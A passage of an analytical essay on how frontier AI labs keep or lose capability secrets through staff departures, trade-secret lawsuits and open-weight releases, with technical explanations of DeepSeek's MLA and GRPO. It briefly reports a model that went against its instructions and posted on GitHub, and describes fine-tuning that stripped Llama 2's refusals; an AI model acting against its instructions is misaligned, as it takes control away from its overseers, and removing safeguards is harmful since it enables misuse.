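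In the terms of the table, Anthropic was trying to keep s small for nearly everyone, which matches the structural half of the adequate level well. However, this is the chief executive's account of his own company, from when Anthropic was far smaller. Each new team that trains, tests or serves a model gives more people a reason to know how it works. Anthropic's published security rules don't show whether his account is still accurate, since they mainly protect weights. For example, the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 for its stronger models require two people to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic expressly excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it promised to stop.

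Google DeepMind's published safety framework likewise sets security levels for weights but barely addresses who inside the company may learn a training method. The best-documented evidence about Google's internal controls is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer. He copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to prosecutors' later indictment, which is summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He stayed at Google until the end of 2023. Ding worked on data-centre infrastructure and his uploads ended more than three years ago, so the case is weak evidence of how DeepMind protects its Gemini models today. DeepMind's formal review of papers restricts what its researchers publish, but they could still discuss their work quite freely inside the company.

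Meta built its closed group around a few dozen expensive recruits. In December 2025 The New York Times reported that TBD Lab, the core of Meta's superintelligence group, worked in a separate space next to Mark Zuckerberg's office. TBD Lab resembles the improving level, at least in its layout, because it is a closed group inside a much larger company and has the leadership's approval. It is unclear whether its members would attribute this separation to danger or to competition.

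Meta also undermined its own silos with the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that recorded the keystrokes and mouse movements of its American employees as training data for AI. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta paused the programme in June 2026 after a security lapse exposed private conversations, prompts and activity logs to workers across the company. Meta said it had found no evidence of malicious access. If such a programme covers researchers, it turns know-how that was only in their heads into files that someone can copy.

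AI agents with access to internal systems are now another way for information to leave a lab. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model had gone against its instructions and posted publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### Where people go

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, published comparable figures on staff turnover in its 2025 *State of Talent Report*. It looked at employees each company had hired at least two years earlier and counted how many stayed for at least two years.

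| Company | Still employed after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Even Anthropic lost one recruit in five within two years, and OpenAI lost one in three. Not all of them were researchers, and not all joined a competitor. Still, a lab that needs to keep a project secret for a year or more must expect a considerable number of people who know parts of it to leave during that time.

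SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic was smaller than either lab and had fewer people who could leave, so these ratios exaggerate how much engineers preferred it. For closure, the number of people moving matters more than their preference, because the lab with the strictest stated policy against publishing capabilities research was hiring people who knew how its rivals worked.

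Those figures predate Meta's hiring campaign of the summer of 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim that Meta's technology chief called misleading. At the end of June, Zuckerberg announced eleven recruits, most of them from OpenAI and the rest mainly from Google and Anthropic. Within weeks, Meta had hired people with recent, first-hand knowledge of three competitors' methods.

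Employers can also pay researchers to stay. Google gave some DeepMind researchers special stock options that vest (become theirs) faster than usual, which Kahn describes as a tactic Google had to adopt to compete with offers like Meta's. Retention pay keeps knowledge inside the company as long as it persuades researchers to stay. But it doesn't convince them that closure is right, and those who stay for the options may leave for a better offer.

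DeepMind lost two of its best-known people in the same week of June 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer and a technical leader of Gemini, announced he was joining OpenAI. Within 48 hours John Jumper, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Demis Hassabis for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic. Google's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday, which Kahn attributed to the news. David Silver, one of DeepMind's first employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, had already left to found a startup, Ineffable Intelligence.

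These departures differ in what a rival could learn from them. Shazeer knows how Google builds its main language models, and OpenAI builds the same kind of model. Jumper's knowledge of proteins may help Anthropic in biology, where it plans to expand, but is less directly useful for its general models. Shazeer's career also shows that one person can join and leave the same lab more than once. He had left Google before, frustrated that it was slow to turn a chatbot into a product, and co-founded Character.ai. In 2024 Google brought him back in a deal that reportedly included $2.7 billion for a licence to his company's technology, and he left again two years later.

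Kahn doubts that money explains the latest moves, since both men were already rich. He reports that current and former employees describe DeepMind as bureaucratic and very risk-averse. Yudkowsky's careful team would have to work under much the same conditions. Unless its researchers agreed with the reasons for the caution, some of them would probably leave during the year when their knowledge was most dangerous.

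Former employees have also founded several of the labs that now compete with the companies they left. A group from OpenAI, including some of the main contributors to GPT-3, started Anthropic in 2021 and had a working model the following year. Arthur Mensch of DeepMind and two researchers from Meta, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded the French company Mistral in April 2023 and released a competitive small model that September. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with Barret Zoph and others.

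Anthropic and Mistral caught up with the field unusually fast, and their founders' experience must have been part of the reason. But the founders could also draw on a large published literature, and investors gave them money for chips because of their reputations. How quickly a new lab catches up is therefore weak evidence of how many secrets its founders brought with them.

Zoph's moves between OpenAI and Thinking Machines put him in a position to carry insights in both directions. He was OpenAI's vice president in charge of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, until he left in 2024 to become the startup's chief technology officer. Early in 2026 Thinking Machines dismissed him, for reasons the two sides dispute, and he returned to OpenAI as head of enterprise sales. That job gave him less occasion to use any methods he brought from the startup,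 and by June he had left OpenAI again.

### What a leaver may take

Most American frontier labs are based in California, which has long treated clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor as void, so an engineer can leave one lab and start at its closest rival within days. The legislature strengthened this ban on non-compete clauses from January 2024. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that employees can sue over the clauses, the ban covers agreements signed in other states, and employers have to tell staff that existing clauses are void.

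English courts, unlike California's, will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had put some of its British staff under six-month non-competes, and some senior researchers under year-long ones, while continuing to pay them. Much of what an AI researcher knows is out of date after a year away. A year is also the minimum lead that Yudkowsky's argument requires, so paid leave keeps research closed better than anything an employer can impose in California. But DeepMind's California staff can take the same insights to a new employer immediately, so the arrangement only works for secrets that stay in London.

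Confidentiality agreements are lawful in both places and still bind employees after they leave. Employees can take any job, but they can't disclose or use the employer's secrets anywhere. An employer that suspects a breach can sue the employee both for breach of contract and under trade-secret law, which also applies to people who never signed an agreement. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, prohibits acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means.

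Researchers who leave a lab may use their general skills anywhere, such as the ability to diagnose unstable training runs, but they must leave behind the lab's code, data and internal documents. A specific recipe that a researcher has memorised is a harder case. In principle, it remains secret even when it exists in someone's memory. But the lab can trace a copied file through its access logs, and it has no such record of a conversation.

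Some American states let an employer argue that a former employee in a very similar job will inevitably use what they know. California's courts reject this argument because, if a judge could stop someone from taking a job for knowing too much, every confidentiality agreement would become a non-compete. Mondaq traces the rule to a 2002 decision, and a 2010 decision added that possessing a secret without using it breaks no law. In 2020 a California court applied similar reasoning in Apple's favour, holding that suing former employees for using their own knowledge in a new job would amount to imposing a non-compete on them retroactively.

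A lab must therefore show that a rival actually acquired or used its secret, which is particularly hard in AI. If a competitor suddenly starts calling a company's customers, the company can guess that someone took its customer list. But outsiders usually can't tell from a language model's behaviour whether its developers copied a particular training method. The developer's internal records might prove it, but a plaintiff normally sees those only after a judge lets the lawsuit proceed. So far the courts have not lowered this requirement for AI companies.

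Knowledge of what failed is even harder to police, and it can be very valuable. Suppose ten methods look promising, exactly one works, and each costs $10 million to test. A lab that tests them in random order will need 5.5 trials on average. If a new employee knows that six of them failed elsewhere, the lab has only four left to test, which on average takes 2.5 trials and saves $30 million. American trade-secret law can protect this kind of negative information. But a rival that uses it leaves no trace in its model or code, because it only skipped some experiments. The new employee may not even have to disclose anything, since looking doubtful when a colleague proposes one of the failed methods could be enough.

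A failed experiment doesn't always show that the method is bad. It can fail because of a programming error, or because the lab tried the method on too small a model. A rival that trusts a new hire's memory of the failure may skip a method that would have worked.

### The lawsuits

Employers filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the current statute took effect in 2016, according to figures from the legal research company Lex Machina, quoted by Mondaq. The best-known AI cases suggest that courts act firmly against people who copy files but do little about what people remember or say.

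Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first engineers and had access to components across all its technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. By the earlier calculation, his share of the company's insights was close to 100%. xAI alleged that he uploaded confidential data to his own storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to take a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, stealing trade secrets, violating California's computer-access law, and committing fraud.

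Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded on 2 September that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. This is about the best legal outcome a lab that wants closure can get. The order came within a week of the lawsuit, but more than five weeks after the alleged upload.

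The FBI also opened a criminal investigation. The lawyer Sarah Tishler explained in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit* that if Li answered questions in the civil case, prosecutors could use his answers, and if he refused, xAI could ask the court to draw conclusions from his silence. In February 2026, the investigation was still going on and no trial had tested xAI's allegations against him.

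xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. It sued in September 2025, arguing that OpenAI had encouraged or at least benefited from the theft of its secrets by people it was recruiting. It pointed to the eight departures, to a recruiter who had used the encrypted messaging app Signal, and to Li and a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who had allegedly copied xAI material at about the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", she wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI's earlier success against Li had weakened its position. Because the restraining order had kept him from ever starting work at OpenAI, nobody could infer that OpenAI had used anything he took.

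xAI tried again in March with a narrower claim. It said that during a recruiting presentation Li had disclosed how xAI trained its model Grok 4, including its methods of reinforcement learning and post-training. According to The Jakarta Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted this information because it was behind in those areas. Of all the claims in these cases, this one comes closest to the way capability insights usually travel, with one expert explaining a method to others.

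Lin dismissed this version on 15 June without permission to amend it. xAI said that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have taken the word to refer to the secrecy of the recruitment. More importantly, she held that a company that passively receives a secret, without doing anything to get it, has not "acquired" it in the legal sense. She reasoned that asking candidates about their previous work was routine, and that treating it as an inducement to steal would expose every employer to lawsuits.

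A candidate who reveals secrets in an interview can still get into legal trouble personally. The company interviewing them usually won't, unless it asked for the secrets or later uses them, and that use would be hard to prove. Blumberg reported in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal. OpenAI asked for just over $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI's suit should never have been filed. The judge refused on 30 September, finding that xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not baseless enough to justify an award, according to Konnath (2026) in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

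A lawsuit that Apple filed against OpenAI in July 2026 shows what a stronger claim would look like, though it concerns consumer hardware and has little to do with AI capabilities. Apple alleges that a former engineer used a login bug to enter its network after leaving and downloaded dozens of files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that a former Apple executive at OpenAI asked job candidates to bring parts and prototypes to their interviews. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. Apple could be this specific because devices, downloads and physical parts leave evidence, which a remembered training method does not.

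The prosecution of Linwei Ding is the main criminal case. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that the files he took covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together to train a model, and a custom networking component. While he was still at Google, a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document as saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said Ding hid his trips to China by having an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

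In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts, each of which carried a maximum of ten years. The judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and exceeded the standard range of zero to six months.

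Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. These measures came almost three years after he left Google, too late to protect a twelve-month lead, though they may discourage others.

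### Whether staff agree with closure

Silos and contracts can make people keep quiet. Yudkowsky's adequate level also requires everyone on the project to understand and agree with closure. This would matter most after someone leaves, when the employer can no longer see what they do. There is little direct evidence of what staff at the frontier labs think about closure.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop using confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements to prevent staff from criticising them over risks. OpenAI had just dropped exit terms under which leavers could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. But the signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. They evidently thought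 that an employee could keep a training method confidential and still speak publicly about danger, which is consistent with closure as Yudkowsky describes it. Thirteen people willing to sign such a letter are hardly a representative sample of lab employees, though.

A much larger group, more than 1,100 people from AI firms, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" when it appeared in July 2026. Their support for a slower pace is a hopeful sign for closure, because someone who fears rapid progress has a reason not to spread a method that would speed it up. But a signatory might instead think that labs should share more with one another so that none feels it has to race. Even if every signatory supported closure, they would be far fewer than the staff of OpenAI alone.

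Complaints about secrecy are easier to find than support for it. DeepMind scientists objected to the restrictions on their papers, and some OpenAI staff found tenting almost impossible to work with. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind employees were contacting him every week in despair over their notice periods and non-competes. People who are content with a policy seldom call a journalist or a former colleague, so these reports exaggerate the discontent. They do show that some staff feel secrecy is imposed on them, which gives them little reason to keep the company's secrets once they leave.

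This matters most in job interviews. Researchers at a closed lab have few recent papers to show, so a new employer can judge them mainly by asking what they worked on, and Lin's ruling confirms that it may ask. A candidate who describes a successful method in detail will seem more impressive than one who declines to. At labs that restrict publication, researchers who stay no longer lose out by keeping quiet, but those who want to leave may still get a worse offer if they keep the secret.

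## What an open-weight release gives away

A lab that releases a model's weights deliberately gives the model to everyone at once, whereas employees who change jobs spread the lab's insights to one rival at a time, usually against the lab's wishes. A rival that downloads the weights gets all of the model's abilities but only part of the knowledge that went into building it.

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, is a good example. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, or from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Open-weight releases usually look like this:

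| Part | Does a downloader get it? | What a rival learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Nothing directly, but the rival can run and modify the model |
| Architecture | Yes | The number and size of the layers, and how they fit together |
| Tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) | Yes | Hints about the languages and code in the data |
| Inference code (the software that runs the model) | Usually | Ways to make the model fast and cheap to run |
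| Technical report | Often | Whatever the developer chooses to tell |
| Training data and its proportions | Rarely | The data recipe |
| Training code | Rarely | How to keep a large training run stable and efficient |
| Failed experiments | Almost never | Which approaches to skip |

Meta could not have kept the architecture secret, because software needs instructions for arranging and combining the weights to run the model. A competitor can also estimate what the model costs to run. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open takes up 816 gigabytes and fits in the 1,024 gigabytes of memory of two top-end Mac Studio computers, as Meta advertises. It uses only about 5% of its parameters for each token, so generating text costs much less than the model's total size suggests.

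The cost of training is harder to work out. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model uses per token, and D the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's announcement gives N but not D. Each trillion tokens would have taken about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, so an outsider's estimate of the total is only as good as their guess about the data.

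Researchers can recover some facts about training data from what a developer releases. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what the sample contained. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used this order to estimate the shares of different languages and of code in the sample, but the sample may differ from the data the developer later used to train the model. Other researchers have extracted long passages of published books from Llama models, which shows that the books were in the training data but not how the developer filtered or weighted them.

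Developers usually keep the data recipe hidden, even in releases they call open source. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Reports of failed experiments are even rarer. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 has a short section on two unsuccessful approaches, which is unusual enough that researchers still cite it as an example.

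### Why a release is permanent

A company that sells access to a model through an API (a connection for other companies' software) can block a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model. Once it has released the weights, it can delete only its own copy. Sometimes it also gives up the legal right to object, because many developers use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is expressly irrevocable.

More restrictive licences are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on one of them. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else.

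Downloaders can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, when its weights already contain the knowledge needed to answer them. Fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little further on new examples, can undo this. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor for less than $200. It then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests on two standard tests.

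Some of a model's protections survive an open-weight release better than others. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the closed Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtering of the training data, safety training, and guardrails in the surrounding system. Someone running an open version themselves can leave out the guardrails and probably undo the safety training. Filtering is harder to reverse because the model never learned the missing material, so the user would have to find it and train the model on it. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before releasing it, but fine-tuning can remove that kind of protection.

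Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous others could make it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It judged that the result was still weaker than o3, a closed model it was already selling. The test is sensible, but its conclusion applies only to the methods available at the time, and people can keep improving the model for years.

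Open-weight models have become more capable since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the updates. Z.ai can't take the model back from anyone who uses it this way.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, where an unfinished AGI is deadly in careless hands, releasing the weights would be worse than publishing every idea behind them, because the recipient would have nothing left to build. For a model well short of AGI, a well-funded rival may learn more from a good paper than from the weights.

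### Weights and ideas

Releasing a model's weights and explaining how the model was made are separate decisions, and developers have done both, neither, or either one alone.

| | Methods explained | Methods mostly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Weights released | Apertus (Swiss public consortium, 2025) | gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) |
| Weights withheld | Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) |

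According to Mozilla, the Swiss consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Another group with enough hardware could follow its work from beginning to end. But a frontier lab would probably learn little from it, because Apertus was well behind the best models when it appeared.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which were capable reasoning models, under an Apache licence. The release may have cost OpenAI some sales, but it revealed hardly any secrets. The architecture was fairly conventional, and OpenAI wrote that it had trained the models with techniques similar to those it used for o3. It had never described those techniques in detail.

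DeepMind did the opposite with Chinchilla, publishing its findings but never releasing the weights. It trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. It found that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion as computation increases. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model using the same amount of training computation. Competitors didn't need the weights to apply the finding to their next training run, as Meta did with the first LLaMA. DeepMind therefore disclosed far more research with Chinchilla than OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

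Most releases fall between these four. When Meta announced the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026, it wrote that it could now match the abilities of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. It attributed this to improvements in "model architecture, optimization, and data curation" but gave no details. In October it released the weights of a later version, so outsiders can study that version's architecture. They still can't see how Meta optimised the training or chose the data, and those two improvements may account for most of the saving.

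### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its policy on weights more often than any other large developer.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | For approved researchers; leaked in March |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Released, with restrictions |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Released, with restrictions |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Released, with restrictions |
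| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Released under Apache 2.0 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Withheld |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Released, with limited commercial terms |
| November 2026 | Muse Ember | Sold through an API |

Meta gave the first LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, and said it limited access to prevent misuse. A week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. Meta's paper had already described the architecture and the mix of training data, so those ideas were public before the weights leaked.

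With Llama 2, Meta released the weights itself and let most companies use them commercially. Zuckerberg argued that openness would speed up innovation and improve safety, since more people could find and fix problems. The Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* reports. But Meta disclosed less about the training data than it had before. The LLaMA paper had listed each source and its share, whereas the Llama 2 paper described the data only as a new mix of publicly available data.

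Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open models in July 2024, in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with the largest Llama 3.1 model. He argued that developers could adapt an open model to their own needs and keep their data private, and that Meta would benefit from their improvements. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had depended on Apple's. He also thought open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Releasing Llama did not cost Meta any revenue, because its business was not selling access to models.

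In the essay, Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage, the weights fit on a portable drive, and most technology companies are poorly protected. This is a reasonable criticism of labs that close their models without securing them. It is a weaker reason to give the weights to everyone, because a thief gets one copy at some risk and may not share it. The argument also doesn't apply to know-how.

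Zuckerberg left open the option of withholding future models. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to release a model if AI's abilities changed significantly. In July 2025, three months after Llama 4, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Meta had reportedly discussed abandoning its largest version, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model.

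Muse Spark was the first product of Meta's new superintelligence group. Meta kept the weights private and at first offered the API only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta didn't explain why in the launch announcement. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes Meta's change of direction as a move towards proprietary models it could charge for. Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

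Meta released the promised open model, Muse Glimmer, in August. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta compressed it to under 20 gigabytes so that it runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison welcomed its Apache licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). Meta trained Glimmer by distillation from the closed Muse Spark, so it shared some of Spark's abilities without revealing how it had built Spark.

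Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. He told a reporter that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing, and he wrote that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger American leadership (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)). He also wanted the world's best open models to be American, at a time when the strongest were Chinese. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests a less flattering motive, that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

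In October Meta launched Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls its most capable models, and withheld their weights. Within four days it also released Muse Spark Open, under a licence that Meta says allows many developers to use the model for free. Meta now seems to withhold the weights of its best model and release those of an older or smaller one. Muse Ember, which followed on 9 November, is an exception. It is the smallest Muse model, but Meta sells it through its own API and through Google's and Oracle's clouds, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

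Commercial incentives explain this history better than danger does. In 2024 Meta could give away its best model because it didn't sell access to any. By late 2026 it was selling three families of Muse models, so it had a product to protect. If Meta withheld Muse Spark in April mainly because of the risk of misuse, it is odd that it released a later version six months afterwards. But Meta says it tested Muse Spark Open against its safety framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will also have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. If the board uses that power, Zuckerberg will no longer decide alone.

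### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek, unlike Meta, is known as much for its papers as for its weights. Two of its methods are examples of published capability insights.

**Multi-head latent attention** (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, reduces the memory a model needs while it is running. A language model generates text one token at a time, using all the earlier tokens to produce the next. For each earlier token it stores a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Every layer stores a separate key and value for each of its attention heads, the parts of the network that process different relationships between tokens. With long documents, this store can take up more memory than the chips have to spare.

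MLA shrinks the store in four steps.

1. The model multiplies its internal description of a token, h, by a matrix that turns it into a much shorter list of numbers, c = W_c h. This short list is the "latent".
2. It stores c, along with a small extra key that records the token's position, and discards the rest.
3. When it needs keys and values, it computes them from the latent: k = W_k c and v = W_v c. All the heads share the same c but use different parts of the matrices.
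4. To save time, the software merges these multiplications with others that the model has to do anyway, so it never has to write out the full keys and values.

DeepSeek's V3 model has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores 576, which is 57 times fewer: 512 for the latent and 64 for the position. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number and with V3's 61 layers, the stored data shrinks from about 512 gigabytes to 9, so the company can serve more users with the same chips. DeepSeek also reported that models with MLA performed slightly better than those with ordinary attention, although it ran those tests itself.

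**Group relative policy optimisation** (GRPO), published in February 2024, reduces the computing power needed to train a model to reason. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good answers, and a correct answer to a hard question should count for more than one to an easy question. The developer therefore needs an estimate of the reward to expect on each question. The standard method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to make that estimate. GRPO instead compares the model's answers to the same question with one another.

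1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer i gets a score relative to its group, A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. Training makes the steps in answers with positive scores more likely, and those in answers with negative scores less likely. A cap on the size of each change keeps the training stable, as does a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

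Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore have to find questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, which is part of the data recipe that DeepSeek did not release.

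DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek reported that the model's single-attempt accuracy on problems from a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

If DeepSeek had released only weights, any competent engineer would still have found MLA, because running a DeepSeek model requires software that implements it. GRPO leaves no such trace in the finished model, and rivals know about it because DeepSeek published a description. Even then, DeepSeek did not release the training data or training code for R1, and Hugging Face started a public project within days to reconstruct them.

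Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained the company's openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought that any advantage from keeping a disruptive technology closed would be short-lived, that publishing attracts talent, and that the company's lasting advantage was its team's experience. So DeepSeek publishes insights that it expects others to find soon and expects to keep its staff's know-how, which is fairly safe as long as researchers rarely leave.

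### Who else releases weights

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Besides DeepSeek, these companies include Moonshot with Kimi K3, Z.ai with GLM-5.3, and the phone maker Xiaomi with MiMo-V2.6. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They say K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their selection of benchmarks, though they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. In Europe, Mistral still releases weights, including those of its Large models.

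Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used, has been moving towards closure. It withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, and in April 2026 Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported further signs of this shift. But Alibaba still releases smaller models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Baidu, by contrast, gave up its commitment to closed models in 2025 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason.

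By early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on a tracker run by researcher Sebastian Raschka, who finds that open models generally arrive two to six months after closed ones of equal ability (HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*). Amazon had just released its first open-weight model, and Nvidia planned to expand its Nemotron family. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* reports that Chinese labs' models still generated 73% of the tokens, and American labs' models 19%, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since most people who use Claude or ChatGPT do so directly.

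Amazon and Nvidia have a motive that OpenAI and Anthropic lack, because they sell or rent out the computing power that customers need to run an open model. They can profit from a model without charging for it, as Meta could in 2024. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang gives an idealistic reason, that the most advanced abilities should be open to as many people as possible. But Meta and Alibaba, the two largest converts to openness, both began to withhold their best models once they had something to sell, so commercial motives seem the better guide to what these companies will do next.

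### Does one open lab break closure for everyone?

The developer of an open-weight model can disclose only what it knows. DeepSeek has never seen OpenAI's training code, and nothing in Muse Spark Open reveals how Anthropic trains Claude. In this narrow sense, an open release doesn't make a closed rival's secrets any less safe.

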